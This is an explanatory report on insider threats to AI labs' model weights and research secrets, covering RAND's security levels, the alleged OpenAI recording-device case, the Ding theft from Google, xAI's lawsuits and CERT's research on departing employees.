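# Security culture in AI labs: protecting model weights and research secrets from insiders

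## What AI labs have to protect, and from which insiders

An AI lab is a company or research group, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains advanced artificial intelligence models. The main targets for thieves are a lab's trained models and its unpublished knowledge of how to make them. A rival company or foreign government that obtained either could skip years of work. Some would-be thieves are hackers who have to break in, while others already have access because they work for the lab, a contractor or a partner company. To guard against theft by insiders, labs rely on background checks, training, access limits and everyday workplace habits.

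### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model without the developer's monitoring and limits.

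Weights are attractive to thieves because they cost a great deal to make and very little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, gives figures for both. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

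The size of model weights makes them easier to protect. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) take up terabytes, and most employees only need to send the model questions, not read the file itself. A lab can therefore keep the weights on a few guarded servers, forbid copies on laptops, and give staff an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. It can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. Anthropic does this, according to a security blogger's summary of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At a limit of one megabyte per second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy out.

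Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and know-how that let a lab train better models, or train them more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "algorithmic insights" and sorts them by the stage at which they help. Some, such as a new model architecture or a better way to clean data, improve the main training run. Others improve a model after that run, or make the finished model faster and cheaper to operate.

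Research secrets are much harder to lock up than weights. A single training recipe may exist as code on several laptops, in a design document, in a company chat thread and in the memories of a dozen researchers. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or get a researcher to talk. Many secrets are also small. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A recording device of the kind found at OpenAI in 2026 could pick up such an idea in a minute but would be useless for stealing terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab cannot assume its best ideas will be easy to protect.

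Research secrets can save a developer a lot of computing power. By one estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain over one year and an eightfold gain over two, so a developer stuck with two-year-old methods would need about eight times the computing power to build the same model. The computing power used to train frontier models also grew about fivefold a year, and multiplying the two yearly gains gives an effective gain of about fifteenfold.

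That estimate is only a rough guide to what one lab's secrets are worth, because it measures the progress of the whole field, and researchers published much of that progress openly, including the transformer. The knowledge that one lab has and its rivals lack is some fraction of the total, and nobody outside the labs can say how large.

The two assets also differ in how long they stay useful to a thief. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they are a single model that a newer one will overtake. A stolen method improves every model its new owner trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have gained no model to run, but could have made all their later models much more usable. A thief without computing power,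 data and skilled engineers, however, can do little with a method except sell it to somebody who has them.

### Four kinds of insider

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, defines an insider as anyone who "betrays trust" through conduct that could do harm. The paper includes unwitting insiders, but "betrays" describes a spy better than an engineer who sends a file to the wrong address by mistake. A simpler definition for a lab is anyone with authorised access who causes harm through it, on purpose or not. These insiders fall into four main types.

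Careless insiders leak secrets without meaning harm, for example by saying too much at a conference or publishing something by accident. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, recounts how Anthropic mistakenly made the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, public in March 2026. The experts in RAND's workshop were most worried about leaks from human sources, through casual talk as well as espionage.

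Self-interested leavers take material to a new employer or their own start-up. The court cases over files copied at Google and xAI involve this kind of conduct. A lab can cancel leavers' accounts on their last day, but they still remember what they learned. RAND's experts judged that even the weakest class of attacker could feasibly get a lab's secrets through former employees.

A recruited or coerced insider acts for somebody else. RAND lists methods including bribery, extortion, seduction and pressure through an organisation that has a hold over the employee. Martin and Mercer think insiders directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, can do the most damage. These insiders combine legitimate access with that power's money, planning and technical help.

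Impostors get hired under a false identity, or under their real one while already planning the theft. But Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders developed the intention to do harm after they joined.

Labs need different measures for different kinds of insider. A background check before hiring can catch an impostor, but it does little to predict whether an honest recruit will run into debt three years later or whether a foreign intelligence service will approach them at a conference. Training is mainly for careless employees, while careful exit procedures and records of who copied what are for departing ones. To detect employees whom outsiders recruit after they join, a lab needs some way to notice changes in their behavior or circumstances. This kind of monitoring is the most intrusive measure and the hardest to get right.

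Security specialists now also treat AI agents, models that act on a company's systems with their own credentials, as possible insiders. Martin and Mercer's definition covers them if "entity" replaces "person".

### RAND's Security Levels and where the labs stand

RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale that much of the field now uses. Each Security Level (SL) describes the strongest attacker a system at that level could probably withstand. The right-hand column gives RAND's rough measure of what that attacker can spend on one operation.

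| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and much more access |
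| SL4 | Routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state support |

RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, most cautiously. Systems at the lower levels are "likely" to stop the attacks they are meant to stop, while an SL5 system is one for which someone could plausibly claim this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to algorithmic secrets, with a separate list of measures for each, so a lab might protect its weights at SL4 and its secrets at SL2.

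RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates at SL3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, but it acknowledges that the measures overlap only in part. A lab could therefore be well defended against criminals and still be vulnerable to its own staff. At this level, RAND has in mind insiders who act with their own resources, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service has the backing that defines SL4 or SL5.

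Labs say little about their own security levels, so most ratings are outsiders' guesses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the latest explicit rating, judging the leading companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 in spring 2026. Lisa Thiergart gave a lower estimate in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights. She said most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. Neither estimate comes from an audit.

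Anthropic's own account is better evidence, and in it the company claims less protection against insiders. According to the blogger's summary, the August 2026 risk report describes protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It places sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer is currently secure against such attackers. If so, "SL3" overstates the labs' security against their own people. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the delay as voluntary and said no incident had prompted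 it.

### Security culture, rules and technical controls

Security culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how people in an organisation treat security when nobody is checking. It supports rules and technical controls but is distinct from both. A rule is an instruction, such as a ban on discussing unreleased models outside the company. A technical control blocks or records an action, for example by preventing a laptop from copying files to a memory stick.

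A former colleague who now works at a competitor might call an engineer and ask why the last training run went so well. The lab's rules forbid answering, but no technical control monitors the call. The engineer's response will depend largely on whether colleagues treat such gossip as normal and whether they would find it odd to report the call the next morning.

Need-to-know is the rule that people see only the information their work requires. If a lab applies it well, a careless or disloyal researcher can give away one method but not the whole recipe.

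Two-person authorisation means that nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. Anthropic requires approval from two parties for access to its weights, so someone trying to steal them would need an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them.

Colleagues who approve requests without reading them are a cultural problem that a better approval system will not fix. Culture can also work against need-to-know restrictions. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and many come from universities, where sharing results is central to the job. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about measures that would slow research or restrict collaboration, they disagreed sharply. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. They differed on whether protecting the secrets was worth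 the disruption, which depends on what a particular lab has and who wants it.

There is little research to settle the matter. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as a less mature discipline than cyber security that relies on customs and practices with limited evidence behind them. RAND's advice on staff, which includes government-style clearances at the highest level, rests mainly on the judgement of the experts it consulted.

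### What is publicly known about stolen weights

In a 2024 report, RAND counted one known case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The count rests on press reports about LLaMA, a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Such leaks are irreversible because guarding the original no longer helps the developer once copies are circulating.

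Nobody has publicly traced either leak to one of the lab's own employees, and as of December 2026 there is no public case of a lab employee stealing frontier weights. Such a theft could still have happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab might never notice, and a lab that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks but never reached the weights. Anthropic was able to contain the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was still running on servers it controlled.

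## OpenAI: the recording device found in 2026 and the warnings before it

Anthropic could end its April 2026 breach by cutting off access, because its model had never left its servers, but a company cannot take back a recorded conversation. In autumn 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in a meeting room its executives used, and US prosecutors charged one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over it. He is awaiting trial and the law presumes him innocent. Most public information about his alleged conduct comes from prosecutors' filings.

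### A recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. He had previously worked at Meta, according to his LinkedIn profile (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*).

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found the recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the US Department of Justice's press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint, somebody had concealed the device in toilet paper and encrypted its contents, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*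 (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company asked its own AI models to identify the device.

Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it or to join meetings there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a news blog's summary of the charges, Alfozan allegedly entered the room on 5 October, five days after staff found the recorder, and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he left a bag unattended in another room. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

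Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan prepared for weeks. They say that before 28 September he used a workplace productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, its meeting rooms, how many people each room held and what was on the calendars. He also allegedly asked a chatbot about the device, using his wife's account. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes some of the requests, including how to build a recorder that runs continuously and saves audio to an SD card, how to make speech trigger the recording, how to listen live through a web browser, and how to encrypt the card and later recover its contents.

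A device like that needs very little storage. Uncompressed speech at a quality good enough for transcription (16,000 samples a second, two bytes each) takes up about 115 megabytes an hour, so an ordinary 32-gigabyte card holds about 275 hours. A two-terabyte file of model weights would fill more than sixty such cards.

The charge is using, or "endeavoring to use", a device to intercept spoken communications. It covers attempts as well as successful recordings, regardless of who the recordings were for.

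### The Saudi contacts and the one-way ticket

ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a memo that prosecutors filed on 18 October, asking the court to keep Alfozan in jail. Prosecutors wrote that he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, as late as 5 October, and that the royal had asked him to join an AI initiative Saudi Arabia was launching. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly answered that he would stay until his stock vested.

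Alfozan had arranged parental leave and held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Investigators found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, that included finding an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. After the arrest, his wife and son left without him on a flight that a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for.

Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool built for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing described in a Reuters story that AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). He also allegedly looked for the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

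An innocent engineer with a new baby who planned to move home for a better job could have sent the same messages, written the same list and bought the same ticket. The searches about executives' visits are harder to explain that way, and the recorder is harder still. Even proof that he planted it would not show whether he was working for a government, a future employer or himself. He could be either of two usual types of insider, a self-interested leaver or a recruited agent, and the two sides still dispute which, if either, he is.

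### The defence and the fight over bail

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bond. Tse asked whether the offer would still stand if bond were $10 million and said it looked like "a blank check".

In November Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked again. He said in his motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that Alfozan still had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" and that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over.

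Tse changed his mind on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, adding that the government "doesn't have that". He set bond at $1 million, ordered an ankle monitor and barred Alfozan from leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to pay $500,000 and three long-term friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He and his friends would lose money if he fled, whereas they would not have if the consulate had paid the bond.

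The judge's remark concerns the claim of foreign espionage, and he made it while deciding whether Alfozan should await trial in jail. It does not settle whether Alfozan planted the recorder.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. They argued that Alfozan had as much reason to leave the country as he had in October, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he has complied with every condition and will not flee. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December.

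### What OpenAI said it had lost

After the arrest, OpenAI announced that it had identified Alfozan, fired him and referred the matter to the FBI. The company said that "at this time" it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

In later filings, prosecutors say that Alfozan also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Investigators also say they found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations (Focal News, 2026, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*). At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many contained discussions that may include trade secrets. Some came with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date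 and content.

OpenAI's statement and the filings can both be true. The statement covers three kinds of asset, which don't include recorded meetings, or photographed documents unless they show code or customer records. It doesn't mention unpublished research or strategy, which a microphone in an executive meeting room would pick up. The statement therefore doesn't rule out that something valuable left the building. OpenAI also made it in October, when the investigation was days old.

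The phrase "may include" in the filings is weak, and the defence can fairly answer that nobody has yet shown a trade secret on any recording. People routinely upload files to Dropbox, so the importance of that allegation depends on which files were uploaded.

OpenAI found the recorder about two days after it believes somebody installed it, but prosecutors describe dozens of recordings. Two working days in a single room would be unlikely to produce that many. If prosecutors are right, some of the recordings probably came from an earlier device or a different place, and OpenAI had missed them. The second recorder in the bag makes that more plausible but doesn't prove it.

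### Years of warnings from staff

The arrest prompted some former employees to describe earlier concerns about OpenAI's internal security. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised such concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took them to top leaders and the board, and some came away convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

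Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, called a monorepo. Anyone with access to it could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. The staff who complained thought a foreign government could obtain sensitive information fairly easily.

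Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition. He wrote on X that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. Extra security slows research and, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, could also complicate plans to go public.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". In response to the complaint about code, OpenAI said that much of its most sensitive work is stored separately under strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains only some of its code and not the model weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

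These accounts deserve somewhat less weight because Reuters names none of the five people and gives no details that would help a reader judge them.

People who warned of a problem have an incentive to see the next incident as proof, and an impression of management's priorities is weaker evidence than a recorded decision. The claim about code is stronger because OpenAI qualified it without denying it.

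OpenAI had begun to strengthen its security before the arrest. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, one of Reuters' sources said. He has since taken charge of a project to secure OpenAI's internal systems. Nobody found the recorder until the end of September, so it cannot have prompted the August reassignment. Taking that many engineers off other work suggests that management saw a large gap in the company's security.

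OpenAI had also been hiring security specialists, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). In August 2025, a month after Alfozan started work, it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. It has recruited from the CIA, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Its offices have turnstiles and walled-off "tented spaces", and private meeting rooms are in a separate area from public ones, with different access rules.

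### What caught the device and what did not

The Justice Department identifies the people who found the recorder only as OpenAI personnel. They may have been doing a routine sweep for bugs, or somebody may have happened to look behind the television. The difference matters for judging how well OpenAI's defences worked, because a company can schedule sweeps but cannot rely on luck.

The cameras were more useful for identifying a suspect than for preventing the recording. They had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, but people have little reason to examine footage of an employee in a corridor until something prompts them to. Once staff had found the device, they knew which television to watch. ABC News describes the pictures of Alfozan checking it as hidden-camera footage, which suggests that OpenAI or the FBI was waiting for whoever came back.

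That approach works when the recorder stores its audio on a card, because its owner has to return for it. A device that sent the sound out over a network would not require a second visit. The chatbot requests about listening live through a browser show why a lab cannot count on the owner returning. Network monitoring might catch such a device if it used the office Wi-Fi, but probably not if it had its own mobile connection.

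The door failed to keep out whoever fitted the recorder around 28 September. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but his alleged visit on 5 October is weaker evidence of a bad lock, because investigators may have wanted the door to open. If OpenAI's zones and turnstiles were already in place in September, they either did not cover this room or did not stop a person with a valid staff badge. A lock that admits only people on the meeting list would have helped, and so would sealing the television's ports.

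Workplace habits could also have helped there. Colleagues can notice an engineer who keeps turning up outside a room he has no business in, and can ask what he is doing if they feel free to. Most people do not ask, particularly in a fast-growing company where many faces are new.

Vetting had little evidence available. A check of employment, criminal and credit records in July 2025 would not have revealed private WhatsApp messages. A duty to report foreign contacts might have, but someone planning to spy would be the least likely to comply. Many honest employees also get job offers from their home countries, so treating such offers as a warning sign would mostly flag innocent people.

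Alfozan's alleged reply about his stock points to a side effect of paying employees in shares that vest over several years. The shares give people a reason to stay even after they have decided to leave, and they keep their badges and accounts in the meantime. A lab that knows about a planned departure can reduce access early, but employees have a strong incentive to keep such plans quiet until their shares vest.

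In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Those controls would have limited the searches and perhaps the photographs, but they would not have stopped the microphone from recording whatever the people in the room were entitled to discuss.

### How AI search changes the risk of wide access

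OpenAI's monorepo was dense and complicated, and Reuters' sources thought this may once have deterred some thieves. An employee could open nearly any file but would not know which ones mattered. To find an unpublished training method, he would have had to learn which team worked on it, what they called it and where they kept the code, and then read enough to understand it. Asking colleagues would have been quicker, but they would have remembered the questions.

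An AI agent removes most of that work. It can read thousands of files, follow references between them and summarize them in plain language. A training recipe scattered across many files is much safer when somebody has to assemble it by hand. With an agent, an employee can make use of every file his account can open, not just those he knows about, so permissions that were harmless in practice become dangerous without anybody changing them.

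Alfozan's alleged searches are a modest example. He allegedly used tools that OpenAI provided to look up meeting rooms, calendars and executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors do not say that he needed to break into anything. Each answer might have been available to many employees, but somebody could combine them to work out which room to bug and when.

AI also makes stolen material easier to use. A person would once have needed weeks to listen to dozens of recorded meetings, and would have spent most of that time on small talk and scheduling. Software can transcribe them in hours and sort the text by subject, as prosecutors say Alfozan did with some of his recordings.

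The same tools help investigators, because searches of a company system leave a record. The queries about rooms and calendars now form part of the case against Alfozan. Using such records to stop a theft in progress is much harder, because engineers look up room sizes every day and an alert on each search would overwhelm the security team. A search about executives' travel, repeated visits to a restricted corridor and upcoming leave would together be more suspicious, but a lab could connect them only by closely monitoring all its staff.

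Restricting access to files is a more reliable defence than monitoring searches, because an agent cannot summarise files that its user's account cannot open. OpenAI says it already restricts access to its most sensitive work. However, each restriction also prevents honest colleagues and their agents from seeing a project they might have improved.

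## Google and xAI: prosecutions and lawsuits over copied files

Restricting access does little against an employee whose job requires the files. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, worked on software that runs its AI data centres, so he could read confidential documents about the company's chips and the systems that link them. From May 2022 he copied more than a thousand files to a personal account. His trial in January 2026 produced an unusually full account of what a large company's security staff saw and when.

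### What Ding copied and why nobody noticed

The number of stolen files grew as investigators went through them. The first charges, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* in March 2024, mentioned more than 500. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) raised the number to over 1,000. By the time of the trial, the total was more than 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets, according to The Wire China, a news magazine whose reporter attended. The secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, its systems built from other companies' chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and none of the charges concerned model weights.

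Google already had many of the usual protections. Ding had signed a confidentiality agreement and a code of conduct, and Google required all staff to take security training when they joined and periodically afterwards. It logged transfers to outside storage services. It also limited the most sensitive documents to people whose work related to them, according to the indictment. Ding's lawyers countered that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, and the jury found that Google had done so.

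Ding copied the material into his own notes before uploading it. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details the monitoring software used to recognise internal documents, such as the original folder and the authors' identifiers. The software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so even a rule that flagged one in 100,000 would have given analysts 60 cases every day.

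A simpler alert that counted files sent to personal accounts, without recognising their contents, might still have worked, since Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day alone. Whether such a rule is practical depends on how many honest employees send themselves that many files on an ordinary day, which did not come out at the trial.

### A second job and a borrowed badge

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020. In June 2022, a few weeks after the first uploads, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He spent five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for running large clusters of AI chips. His contract barred him from outside work in Google's lines of business, and he did not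 tell Google about either company.

In late 2023 he went back to China to raise money. He left his badge with his intern and asked her to scan it from time to time so he would seem to be at the office in California. She testified she did not know why he was away. She also said colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023.

The habit of faking badge scans weakened a security control. Google had an alert that was supposed to fire when an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch. Staff who thought of the scans as attendance records saw little harm in faking them, and an intern would find it hard to refuse a senior colleague a favour. Security training could have explained that the scans also help to catch intruders.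 Google could also have stopped using them to check attendance, which would have removed most people's reason to fake them.

### The inquiry that Google closed

Google did not catch Ding uploading files until December 2023, when he sent 66 to a second personal account while in China. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

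Investigator Bradley Fuller called Ding by video on 8 December, when it was one in the morning in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and Ding looked dishevelled. Someone scanned Ding's badge at the California office the same day. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's non-public information, and Fuller closed the case.

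Google's logs had already recorded the earlier uploads, but investigators did not find them until three weeks later. In the meantime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and therefore after signing the statement. On 14 December he also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

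Ding's account kept working after he resigned. Two days later he tried to open a range of internal documents, some of which the system blocked. That night someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November. Google cut off his network access within about an hour. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his work laptop before Google locked it remotely. The deletions did not hide much, because Google's logs recorded both them and the uploads. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January, and agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

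### Conviction, partial acquittal and sentence

The jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. His lawyers had argued that the notes were a personal record of his work and that he never used, sold or passed on the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone.

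In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions and upheld the other seven convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want to make money off the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

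Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

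The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss. A light sentence is easier to justify when the thief never built anything, but it also means labs should not expect the threat of prison to deter many people. Peter Kim, a former Broadcom engineer, did consult the chip company's stolen secrets in his new job at a Chinese start-up and received eight months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

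### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Labs more commonly worry about engineers leaving for a nearby competitor than about engineers who, like Ding, want to start a company abroad. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, after selling about $7 million of company stock and accepting a job at OpenAI. According to the complaint, Li admitted at a meeting that he had taken files, and xAI later found more on his devices that he had not mentioned. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its material.

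xAI then sued OpenAI as well, and that case failed. On 15 June 2026 Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She did not let xAI try again. It had already rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li copied anything.

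The two lawsuits required different evidence. A company can look for copying in its own logs and laptops, but evidence that a rival used the material is on the rival's computers or in its staff's conversations. A plaintiff has to allege something specific about that use before a court will let it look there. A lab that loses secrets to a competitor may therefore have a reasonable case against the former employee but almost none against the competitor.

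### What CERT found about employees who steal as they leave

Both stories fit patterns that researchers described long before the current AI boom. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of insider crime since the early 2000s. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), by Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and colleagues, analysed 48 thefts. The thieves were usually scientists, engineers, programmers or salespeople who already had access to what they took. They were seldom system administrators, whom companies tend to watch most closely.

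CERT found two main patterns of insider theft. "Entitled independents" act alone and take work they helped create and feel they own, often after a disappointment over pay or promotion and usually to help them in their next job. "Ambitious leaders" have a larger plan, such as founding a company or supplying a foreign organisation. They take material beyond their own work and may recruit colleagues to get it.

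Ding partly fit both descriptions. He told FBI agents that he took notes on confidential material "only for my career", which is how an entitled employee talks. The judge ruled that interview inadmissible, so the jury never heard it. Ding was also founding a company, and he copied documents about chips that many other people had designed.

Many of the thieves in CERT's cases took at least some of the material within a month of leaving, so CERT advised companies to check departing employees' recent transfers. Ding, however, resigned 19 months after his first upload and nearly eight months after the last of the large batches. A search of his final 30 days at Google would have found the 66 files the company already knew about and missed the other thousand.

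The finding about timing may also partly reflect how companies look for thieves. The 48 known cases include only people who got caught. If companies mostly check employees' downloads around the time they resign, they will mostly catch people who copied files then. Someone who copied slowly over two years, or who took only what they remembered, would be much less likely to appear in CERT's data. The cases are also old enough that few, if any, involve AI research.

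### What people may take in their heads

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether a Google document library was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. He was only partly right, because employees can take their general skill and experience anywhere, but trade secret law can still protect a specific secret they have memorised. In practice the line between the two is very hard to draw. A researcher who spent six months learning that a promising training method fails at large scale will not try it again at the next lab. This saves the new lab a lot of computing power and leaves no trace of the old lab's secret in its code.

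Companies in some places reduce this problem with non-compete agreements, which bar people from working for a rival for a set period after they leave. California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids these agreements for almost all employees, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states. Courts elsewhere have sometimes blocked a move on the theory that the employee would inevitably use old secrets in the new job, but California's courts reject that theory. The order against Li was possible because xAI alleged that he had taken files, and an engineer who knew as much but took none could have joined OpenAI immediately.

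The rule has benefits that a lab worried about secrets may overlook, since labs hire researchers from competitors as well as losing researchers to them. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that Silicon Valley overtook its rival technology district near Boston partly because engineers could move freely between firms and take their know-how with them.

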